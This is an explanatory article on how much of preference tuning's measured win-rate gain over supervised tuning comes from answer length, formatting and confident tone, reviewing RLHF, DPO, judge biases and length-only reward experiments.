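# How much of preference tuning's measured gain over supervised tuning comes from answer length and style

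## What is compared, and how answer style can distort the result

In preference tuning, developers of chat assistants train a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. This stage usually follows supervised tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Developers often report the benefit of preference tuning as a win rate. They put the same questions to a supervised model and a preference-tuned one, show a judge both answers, and count how often the judge picks the preference-tuned model's answer. Judges usually pick it more often. But preference-tuned answers also tend to be longer, more heavily formatted and more confident in tone, and a judge may like those qualities for their own sake. Since at least 2023, researchers have been trying to work out how much of the gain remains once they account for these qualities.

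### From example answers to preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by sampling one token at a time. Pretraining on a large body of text makes it good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering questions. Supervised tuning (SFT, for supervised fine-tuning) continues training on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers.

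*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose approach much later work followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 training prompts. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on prompts the contractors had made up and 88 on prompts from OpenAI's customers. A model that imitates these examples should also be brief.

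People often find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and preference data rely on this. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The choices are noisy, with two contractors agreeing about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to predict how well a judge would like the answer. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

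P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting means adjusting r until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only which answer won, not why, so if the contractors pick longer answers slightly more often than the content warrants, the best-fitting score will include a bonus for length.

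The second step trains the language model to score well. In early RLHF this was mostly the job of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the model's probabilities towards answers with higher scores. The quantity to maximise is reward minus a penalty:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

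π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. π_ref is the supervised model from which training started. E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes to them, and β is a positive number that sets the price of drifting away from π_ref. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so the second term goes by the name of KL penalty. It is there because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was fitted to. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. When they tried no penalty at all, or one a hundred times larger, human ratings of the answers were poor in both cases.

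Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore train the language model on the pairs themselves, by minimising the average of

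−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. In effect each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. DPO does not escape the length problem. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out, the update encourages verbosity whenever the preferred answers in the data are systematically longer.

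### What a win rate measures

A win rate needs an evaluated model m, a baseline b, a set of prompts and a judge, which can be a person or another language model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

winrate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

where z_m and z_b are the two models' answers to prompt x, f is the probability that the judge prefers z_m, and E_x is the average over prompts. A model compared with itself gets 50%. AlpacaEval, the benchmark they work on, has 805 fixed prompts and uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge, which is far cheaper than paying people.

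The choice of judge can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries of Reddit posts with PPO summaries. People preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 picked it 47% of the time when prompted only to choose the better summary, and 54% when the prompt also mentioned concision. On individual pairs, GPT-4's choices matched people's about as often as people's choices matched one another's, so a judge can agree with people reasonably well on individual pairs and still favor a different method overall.

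InstructGPT is the classic example of a reported gain. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with a baseline, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after supervised tuning on contractors' answers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points), 23 points above an even split. Two other versions of GPT-3, which the team had tuned on public collections of language tasks, were preferred to the same baseline in 26.8% and 29.8% of comparisons. People who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data ranked the models in much the same way.

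The two models behind that figure differ by more than preference tuning. The baseline was trained on the example answers for 16 passes, while the supervised model from which PPO started had only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. The team also used reward-model scores to select the baseline, so the contractors' preferences had already shaped it a little. The 73.4% is a raw count, not adjusted for length. The instructions told judges to value answers that were not overly long or rambling, which should have limited any reward for padding. However, in a separate test on prompts likely to elicit toxic text, judges preferred the supervised baseline least, and the team suggested that it might be writing very short or degenerate answers.

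### When style distorts the comparison

Style here means how an answer is presented, including its length, headings, bold text, lists, emoji and tone. It distorts a win rate only if preference tuning changes the style and the judge also responds to style apart from quality. A judge's bias toward long answers would favour neither model if tuning left style unchanged, and without that bias, longer answers could win only on their content.

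Preference tuning changes the length of answers. When Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied PPO to a supervised model on a question-answering dataset, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt defines the word "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses it. The contractor's example answer is a single sentence of 14 words, while InstructGPT's is about 55 words long because it defines the word again before using it.

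Judges give longer answers better marks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this in medical question answering, even among answers to the same question marked by the same judge. It is much harder to establish whether judges respond to length apart from quality, because the extra text can contain very different things.

The extra text in a longer answer is sometimes useful information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write detailed, ordinary and concise answers, and a GPT-4 judge preferred them in that order. Length and quality can be almost impossible to separate in such material. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used texts generated to differ in quality, and the longer text was the better one in 99.3% of the pairs. Human judges picked the better one in only 66.9%, so always choosing the longer text would have been more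 accurate.

Sometimes the extra length adds nothing, like the second definition of serendipity. Hu and colleagues pasted the same answer three times over, and it lost to the single copy. Their judge was evidently not just counting words, though ordinary padding is less blatant. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a way to distinguish judges that favor length from judges that track quality. It compares an answer with a copy padded with filler, and separately compares a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge that favors length will choose the longer text both times, while one that tracks quality will choose it only in the second comparison.

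Length sometimes hides errors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote around 150 words on what "some experts" believe about socks and altered states of the brain, and never rejected the premise. Ouyang and colleagues chose that prompt to illustrate a weakness and don't report that anyone preferred the answer, but a hurried judge might mistake it for a careful one. Hu and colleagues split an answer's quality into "information mass", which grows with length, and "desirability", which includes correctness. Under that scheme, an invented detail adds information mass just as a true one does, and it counts against the answer only if the judge notices that it is false.

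### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, one from a preference-tuned model and one from its supervised baseline. The tuned model's answer is longer in 80 of the pairs and wins 56 of those (70%). It wins 8 of the other 20 (40%), so its raw win rate is 64%.

An obvious way to adjust for length is to weight the two groups equally, as though the tuned model wrote the longer answer only half the time. That gives (70 + 40)/2 = 55%, which cuts the lead over an even split from 14 points to 5.

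Whether the 9-point difference between 64% and 55% is an artefact depends on what the extra text in those 80 pairs contains, which we can't determine from the votes. Suppose the prompts ask for help with household repairs. If the extra text is usually a step that the baseline left out, the tuned model's answers are better, and equal weighting discards a real improvement. If it is filler, 64% is too high and 55% is probably closer. If it is wrong but confidently worded, and the judge failed to check it, even 55% may be too high, and a well-informed judge might prefer the baseline.

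The 55% also rests on the assumption that the two groups differ only in which answer is longer, and they may well differ in other ways. Perhaps the tuned model writes the shorter answer mainly when it answers a different question from the one asked, in which case the 40% mostly reflects those errors rather than brevity. The size of the length difference matters too. The tuned answers might be 300 words longer in the first group and 10 words shorter in the second, and weighting the groups equally does not correct for that.

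The 64% figure correctly measures how often this judge picks the tuned model's answers, with no adjustment for length or style. That may be useful to a developer whose users have preferences like the judge's, but it doesn't measure how much better the answers are.

### Mediator or confounder

Much of the literature calls length a confounder. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, covers length, headers, lists and bold text under "confounder analysis", and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) warns that response length "can confound" such evaluations. Strictly speaking, a confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, age confounds a comparison of illness rates between coffee drinkers and everyone else if older people drink more coffee and fall ill more often.

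When a tuned model is compared with its baseline, length is a mediator, a variable in the middle of a causal path, because training affects length and length affects the judgment. It is not a confounder, because developers chose which model got the preference tuning, and the change in length followed from that choice. Dubois and colleagues use both terms in the same paper, but in their regression correction they treat length as an "undesirable mediator" and ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

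Confounders and mediators call for different treatment. Anyone who wants to know what coffee does to health should remove the influence of age, a confounder. Removing the influence of a mediator, such as answer length, changes the question. The total effect of preference tuning on the judge includes whatever passes through length, while the direct effect leaves it out. Which effect one wants depends on whether the added length made the answers better, and adjusting the votes cannot settle that. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where the public compares chatbots, likewise notes that adjusting for formatting may remove either a bias or part of what made the stronger models' answers good.

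Length can fairly be called a confounder when the question is instead whether a judge preferred a particular answer because it was correct, since correct answers may also be longer. A similar problem complicates estimates of a direct effect. Thoroughness makes an answer both longer and better, so it confounds the effect of length on judgment, and an analyst who holds length fixed will also partly hold thoroughness fixed.

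*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a case where answer length may have distorted a measurement. After style training made the model's answers about ten times shorter, an automatic detector found certain disclosures in them much less often. The paper tries adjusting for answer length, concludes that this over-adjusts, and instead assigns target lengths and compares the results by target. Assigned length reproduced most of the gap. The paper claims only that length is *sufficient* to produce most of such a gap, since the style training could have produced the original one in another way.

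## Whether judges favour longer, formatted and confident answers

Researchers separate the effects of style and content on a judge by editing the answers. In the simplest design, they change the style of an answer, try to keep its content the same, and ask a judge to compare the two versions. A judge that responds only to content should call a tie or pick each version about half the time. In other experiments, researchers also add errors to some answers to see whether a longer or more confident answer can win despite being wrong.

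### Padded answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of whether model judges favour padded answers. The team picked 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, all responding to questions from MT-Bench, its set of 80 multi-turn questions for chat assistants. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the team put the reworded list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer as better. Anthropic's Claude-v1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), while GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). All three judges rated two identical answers as a tie, so the failures weren't just random guessing.

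Twenty-three answers is a small sample, but the gap between 21 failures and 2 is too large to be due to chance. However, the test covers only one kind of padding, repetition, which a careful reader would notice quickly.

Later results differ in direction as well as size. *Judging the Judges* scores each judge on padded pairs, with positive scores meaning a preference for the padded answer. Three of its five judges, labelled Pro, Flash and Llama, scored between +0.24 and +0.44. Claude scored −0.12, a mild preference for the unpadded answer, and GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. All five chose a complete answer over a truncated copy with 88% to 100% accuracy, so Claude's preference for shorter text did not extend to answers with something missing.

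*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 language-model judges on MT-Bench. The largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 were below 0.005. The paper used a single rubric and one fixed measure of bias based on length differences, and it warns against generalising beyond them. Its numbers may not be comparable with those in *Judging the Judges*. Recent judges probably reward crude padding less than Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 did, but the two 2026 papers leave it unclear how many still do.

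### Reward models that penalise length

Reward models also differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Maths suits this test because short and long solutions can reach the same correct answer.

For each problem, a Llama model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). The same model then wrote a longer version of the correct solution (477 words). Fein and colleagues counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the short version and then the long one.

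| Reward model | Accuracy, correct solution concise | Accuracy, correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, which dates from 2023, is far more accurate when the correct solution is the verbose one. When the correct solution is concise, its accuracy is 49.5%, about what guessing would give. It apparently doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and gives the longer one a higher score. All four newer models are less accurate when the correct solution is verbose, by between 7.5 and 25 points.

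Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the resulting models penalised length. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers overcorrected, which is plausible. But the lower scores may also be fair, because the rewriting prompt asked for the same answer with more explanation, and an extra 300 words could easily include a mistake or a confusing step.

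A second experiment makes length itself the likelier cause. The team averaged each reward model's internal activations over verbose solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to unit length. Call the resulting direction p. They then replaced each activation h with

h − (p · h) p

which deletes the part of h that lies along p. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones barely moved (81.2% to 81.9%). DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, roughly chance, as one would expect if it had been going by length. The edit did much less for Skywork-Llama-8B, which rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%. And p could also pick up other things that distinguish the rewrites, such as sloppier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out the alternative.

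The penalty on verbose maths doesn't apply to every kind of answer. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with more varied prompts, all five models' scores tended to rise with length. The rank correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Answers on that benchmark differ in content as well as length, so some of the correlation may reflect better content in the longer answers. Whether the newer models favour longer or shorter answers depends on the task and on whether the comparison holds correctness fixed.

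### Long answers with errors in them

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether length can make up for mistakes. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, and edited the results by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct, while others had one minor factual error, about three minor errors, or about three major ones. Others were factually correct but misspelled or ungrammatical. Each type had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

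Pairing every type with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and a group of 377 crowd workers each judged them. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A lead of d points means an expected win share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so an answer type with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%.

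| Answer type | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 Elo points above short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. The experts rated the same long answers 137 points below the short correct ones. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also rated short correct answers above long ones with major errors, but they rated long answers with minor errors above short correct ones, GPT-4 by 110 points and Claude-1 by 130.

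Wu and Aji conclude that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. For grammar, this is true of the two language models but not of the experts, who rated ungrammatical answers 216 points above those with major errors. The crowd workers rated answers with major errors only 10 points above ungrammatical ones, a negligible difference. Their choices also agreed with the experts' barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so many of them may not have read closely. The expert ratings are also imprecise, because they rest on only about 33 comparisons for each answer type.

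This test did not isolate the effect of padding, because a 100-word answer usually includes something that a 50-word answer leaves out. GPT-4 rated correct long answers 386 points above correct short ones, equivalent to winning about 90% of comparisons, but it had been instructed to consider the level of detail. Preferring the longer of two correct answers could therefore be sensible. Ranking a long answer with about three errors above a short correct one is harder to defend.

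When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy alone, it rated short correct answers 165 points above long ones with minor errors, so it could evidently tell the difference. Crowd workers asked the same thing still rated the long answers with errors higher (1036 to 963). For GPT-4, at least, the overall judgment seems to have traded accuracy against detail, so a win rate from such a judge depends on how much weight the prompt gives to detail.

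### Lists, bold text and emoji

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a researcher can remove the bold from an answer without changing a word. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained a given feature, made copies without it, and had models judge 200 pairs for each feature. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and a tie counted as half a win, the version with the feature had a win rate of 89.5% for bold text, 88.75% for an affirmative tone, 87.25% for links, 86.75% for emoji, 80.5% for exclamation marks and 75.75% for lists.

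Six open preference models varied much more. Five of them chose bold text at least 77.5% of the time, but the rates for emoji ranged from 15% to 97.25%. One of them, OffsetBias, came from an attempt to train several biases out of an existing reward model. The original model chose lists 68.5% of the time, and OffsetBias chose them 84% of the time. The debiasing data did not target formatting and apparently strengthened the preference for lists.

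Zhang and colleagues also describe a bias among human evaluators, but their evidence is weaker because they did not show people the matched pairs. Instead, they counted formatting in the answers from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%. But winning answers were also longer, and stronger models may use more lists, so people could be rewarding better content that happens to come with formatting.

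Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human votes on controlled pairs of answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Because a rewrite can also differ from the original in unintended ways, they had GPT-4o rewrite the exaggerated answer back to normal and compared the two rewrites. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models and three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored the same pairs.

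The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. People liked the structured answers too, and the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in only about 15% of the list pairs. A strong preference for lists is therefore not necessarily a fault in a model meant to predict what people choose. Across all five features, models and people disagreed in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people most often on jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. For the language-model judges, length was one of the features with the largest gaps.

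However, the length rewrites also changed the content slightly. In one example, the base answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and that it lowers cortisol. A judge could reasonably choose that version for its detail or reject it for its stilted prose, so the 60.1% does not isolate judges' preference for length.

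### How little data it takes

A reward model can learn to favour formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and deleted every pair that contained the feature they were studying. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs chose lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one didn't.

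Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, 0.14% had little effect (61%), but 0.7% raised the preference to 88%. Given the size of the original dataset, 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

The team then trained a language model with DPO. They sampled five answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a preference pair. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-it, already used a lot of lists and bold text, and training with the biased reward models made it use more. So a small bias in the preference data can affect the final model's style.

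Real preference data can be much more lopsided than this. In 2,500 examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined from the data behind their four reward models, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list-like structure. They may have liked the structure itself or the content that came with it, so the imbalance may be partly deserved.

### Confident wording

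Confidence could also distort judgments by making people less likely to notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) put a hidden instruction before each prompt, telling the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, or to use simple or complex language. Five models wrote 1,500 answers in all. Crowdworkers marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the authors marked 300 of the answers themselves.

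The crowdworkers reported factual errors least often in assertive answers, where the authors found them most often. For these answers, the crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2% and the authors in 24.6%. The rates were 4.3% and 20.3% for answers written without a tone instruction, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers.

The instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the share of refusals, which Hosking and colleagues left out of the error rates, rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers' own ratings are also a shaky standard, because they cover only 300 answers, or about 60 for each of the five styles. The researchers had also designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers almost certainly missed many errors, but the exact ratios are less certain.

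Answers rated as more assertive also tended to be rated higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may make an answer seem better, but that quality may also make it seem more assertive. At a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. It is very preliminary, because the two models also differ in size, data and developer. Other researchers have tested more directly whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

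Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, used a cleaner manipulation, changing only the words that express degree of certainty. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", while the confident one used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Each of 800 participants saw one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict and its explanation. The team had planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in many of the explanations.

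When the explanation was hedged, 50.4% of participants said it contained an error, compared with 47.0% when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These averages seem to include explanations with no planted error, so some of the drop may be fewer false alarms. However, tone had the largest effect on omissions, which were real flaws.

Confident wording did not make people trust the model more. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 2.56 for hedged explanations and 2.70 for both neutral and confident ones, and agreement with the verdict also hardly changed. Participants who missed a planted error did report much more trust (3.12) than those who spotted it (1.99), but even if spotting the error caused that whole difference, a ten-percentage-point fall in detection would raise average trust by only about 0.1, too little for a study of this size to detect. It is hard to say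 whether such an effect would show up in a win rate, because Park and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between two answers.

Reward models respond to hedging much more strongly. Fein and colleagues placed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated without hedging. Across four sets of questions, hedging reduced the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time, even though it led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The penalty for hedging was often large enough to put a wrong answer first, although it is reasonable to score a hedged correct answer somewhat below a direct one, which is more useful.

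### From a judge's bias to a model's gain

When two answers have identical content, even a slight preference for bold text can decide most of the pairs, because the judge has nothing else to go on. GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% preference for bold text therefore doesn't show that bold text explains a large part of the win rates it awards.

As a rough illustration, the Bradley-Terry model converts a win share of 89.5% into a score advantage of ln(0.895/0.105), or about 2.1 points, for the bold version. If the plain answer's content is worth one point more, the bold answer still wins about 76% of the time. If it is worth five points more, the bold answer wins about 5% of the time. Because the experiment used identical content, it measures the advantage from bold text but not how much two real models' answers usually differ in content.

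The effect on a win rate also depends on how much training changed the model's style. None of these experiments compares a preference-tuned model with its own supervised baseline, so they can't measure how much of preference tuning's gain came from style.

Adding up the separate biases wouldn't give that number either, because preference tuning tends to change several features together and their effects may overlap. For instance, a list often makes an answer longer, so a judge's preferences for lists and for length could be partly the same. The biases could also cancel out, as they might if a reward model scores bold text higher but long solutions lower.

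Prompting a model to be more verbose raises its AlpacaEval score, so style alone can change a win rate. But the size of that increase does not show how much of an earlier gain came from length. Measuring that requires an experiment or a length correction on the models that produced the gain, with the same prompts and judge.

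## Training on a reward for length alone

To test how much length matters, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model in an ordinary RLHF setup with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens in an answer. Judges preferred the resulting model to its supervised baseline about as often as they preferred the ordinary RLHF model to that baseline. In two of the three settings, however, picking longer answers from the supervised baseline didn't help. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls this work the "cleanest precedent" for an apparent gain in quality that is mostly a gain in length.

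### Ordinary PPO on three datasets

The team used Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, and three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, and people chose the preferred answer in each pair. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair under different instructions, for instance to be unhelpful in one of them, and the instructions determine which reply is labeled preferred.

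For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model and ran PPO starting from a supervised model. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for training by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. They then sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts and had them judged by AlpacaFarm, a panel of 12 simulated annotators that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003.

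The panel preferred the PPO model to the supervised baseline 58% of the time on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The team limited answers to 256 tokens, so the limit probably cut off most Stack answers after PPO.

### How much of the reward gain comes from longer answers

PPO also raised the average reward-model score. This gain could come from better answers of the same length or from longer answers, which score higher. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the supervised and PPO answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the supervised answers' average score from the PPO answers' average. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by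 the total gain gives the share that a shift to longer answers does not account for.

Suppose answers fall into two length buckets. In the short bucket, supervised answers score 0.0 on average and PPO answers score 0.1. In the long bucket, they score 0.8 and 0.9. If 90 of 100 supervised answers are short and 90 of 100 PPO answers are long, the overall averages are 0.08 for supervised answers and 0.82 for PPO answers, a gain of 0.74. But PPO answers are only 0.1 better within each bucket, so the non-length share of the gain is 0.1/0.74, or about 14%.

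The table below shows the results. Its last column comes from a second set of PPO runs with three times the KL penalty, which kept the model closer to its starting point.

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain within buckets | Non-length share | Non-length share, high KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

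On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward was associated with longer answers. On Stack, about half of the gain was, possibly because the supervised answers were already close to the length limit.

The 2.0% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks. A length bucket is informative only if it contains answers from both models, and few did because supervised answers averaged 100 tokens and PPO answers averaged 230. The comparison therefore depends on unusually long supervised answers and unusually short PPO answers, which may have come from different kinds of question. Singhal and colleagues ran the high-penalty version for this reason, and it gives 15.1%. That share is still small, and the total gain in this version is much smaller (0.20).

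The method also attributes to length the effects of anything that comes with it, such as a useful explanation that takes 50 tokens. The scores come from the same reward model that PPO was maximising, so they show what PPO exploited rather than what the judges liked.

### A formula in place of the reward model

For the length-only runs, the team kept PPO and the KL penalty but used this reward:

R(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

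len(y) is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target: 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64, one of 156 tokens earns 1, and one of 230 tokens earns 0.53. The formula therefore rewards answers for being close to a chosen length, and the 230-token average that ordinary PPO reached would score worse than the supervised model's 100. The team did cap WebGPT answers at 156 tokens during training, though. If the cap applied to these runs too, the model never overshot the target and could always earn more by writing more.

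Singhal and colleagues added two comparisons. In one, they removed the KL penalty from the length-only runs. In the other, they sampled eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest, without any further training. The table gives each method's win rate over the supervised baseline, with the average answer length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
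| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the differences of one or two points between the top two rows could be due to chance. This panel detected no benefit from using a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of human or synthetic preferences instead of a target length.

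### Why the length-only model won

A judge preference for longer answers could explain the results on Stack, but not on WebGPT or RLCD. On Stack, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time. On WebGPT, the longest of eight supervised answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest-of-eight answers were also longer than the length-only model's, but won 52% of the time, compared with 64% for the length-only model. Removing the KL penalty made answers longer still and lowered the win rate on both WebGPT and RLCD.

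So training on length must have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive or rambling text is improbable under the supervised model, so the penalty discourages it, and the model has to reach the target length in some other way, perhaps by being more descriptive. This would explain why the version without the penalty did worse, but they did not examine the answers' content to test it.

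The longest-of-eight baseline is also a flawed measure of how much length helps. The longest of eight random samples may well be the one that went off topic, and the judges may have marked it down for that. The baseline's result is good evidence that longer answers don't automatically win, but weaker evidence that a longer answer of the same quality wouldn't win.

Ordinary PPO and length-only PPO may also have achieved equal win rates against the supervised baseline for different reasons. On WebGPT, the ordinary PPO answers were nearly twice as long as the length-only ones, so one model could be winning by answering more fully and the other by avoiding answers that are too short to be useful.

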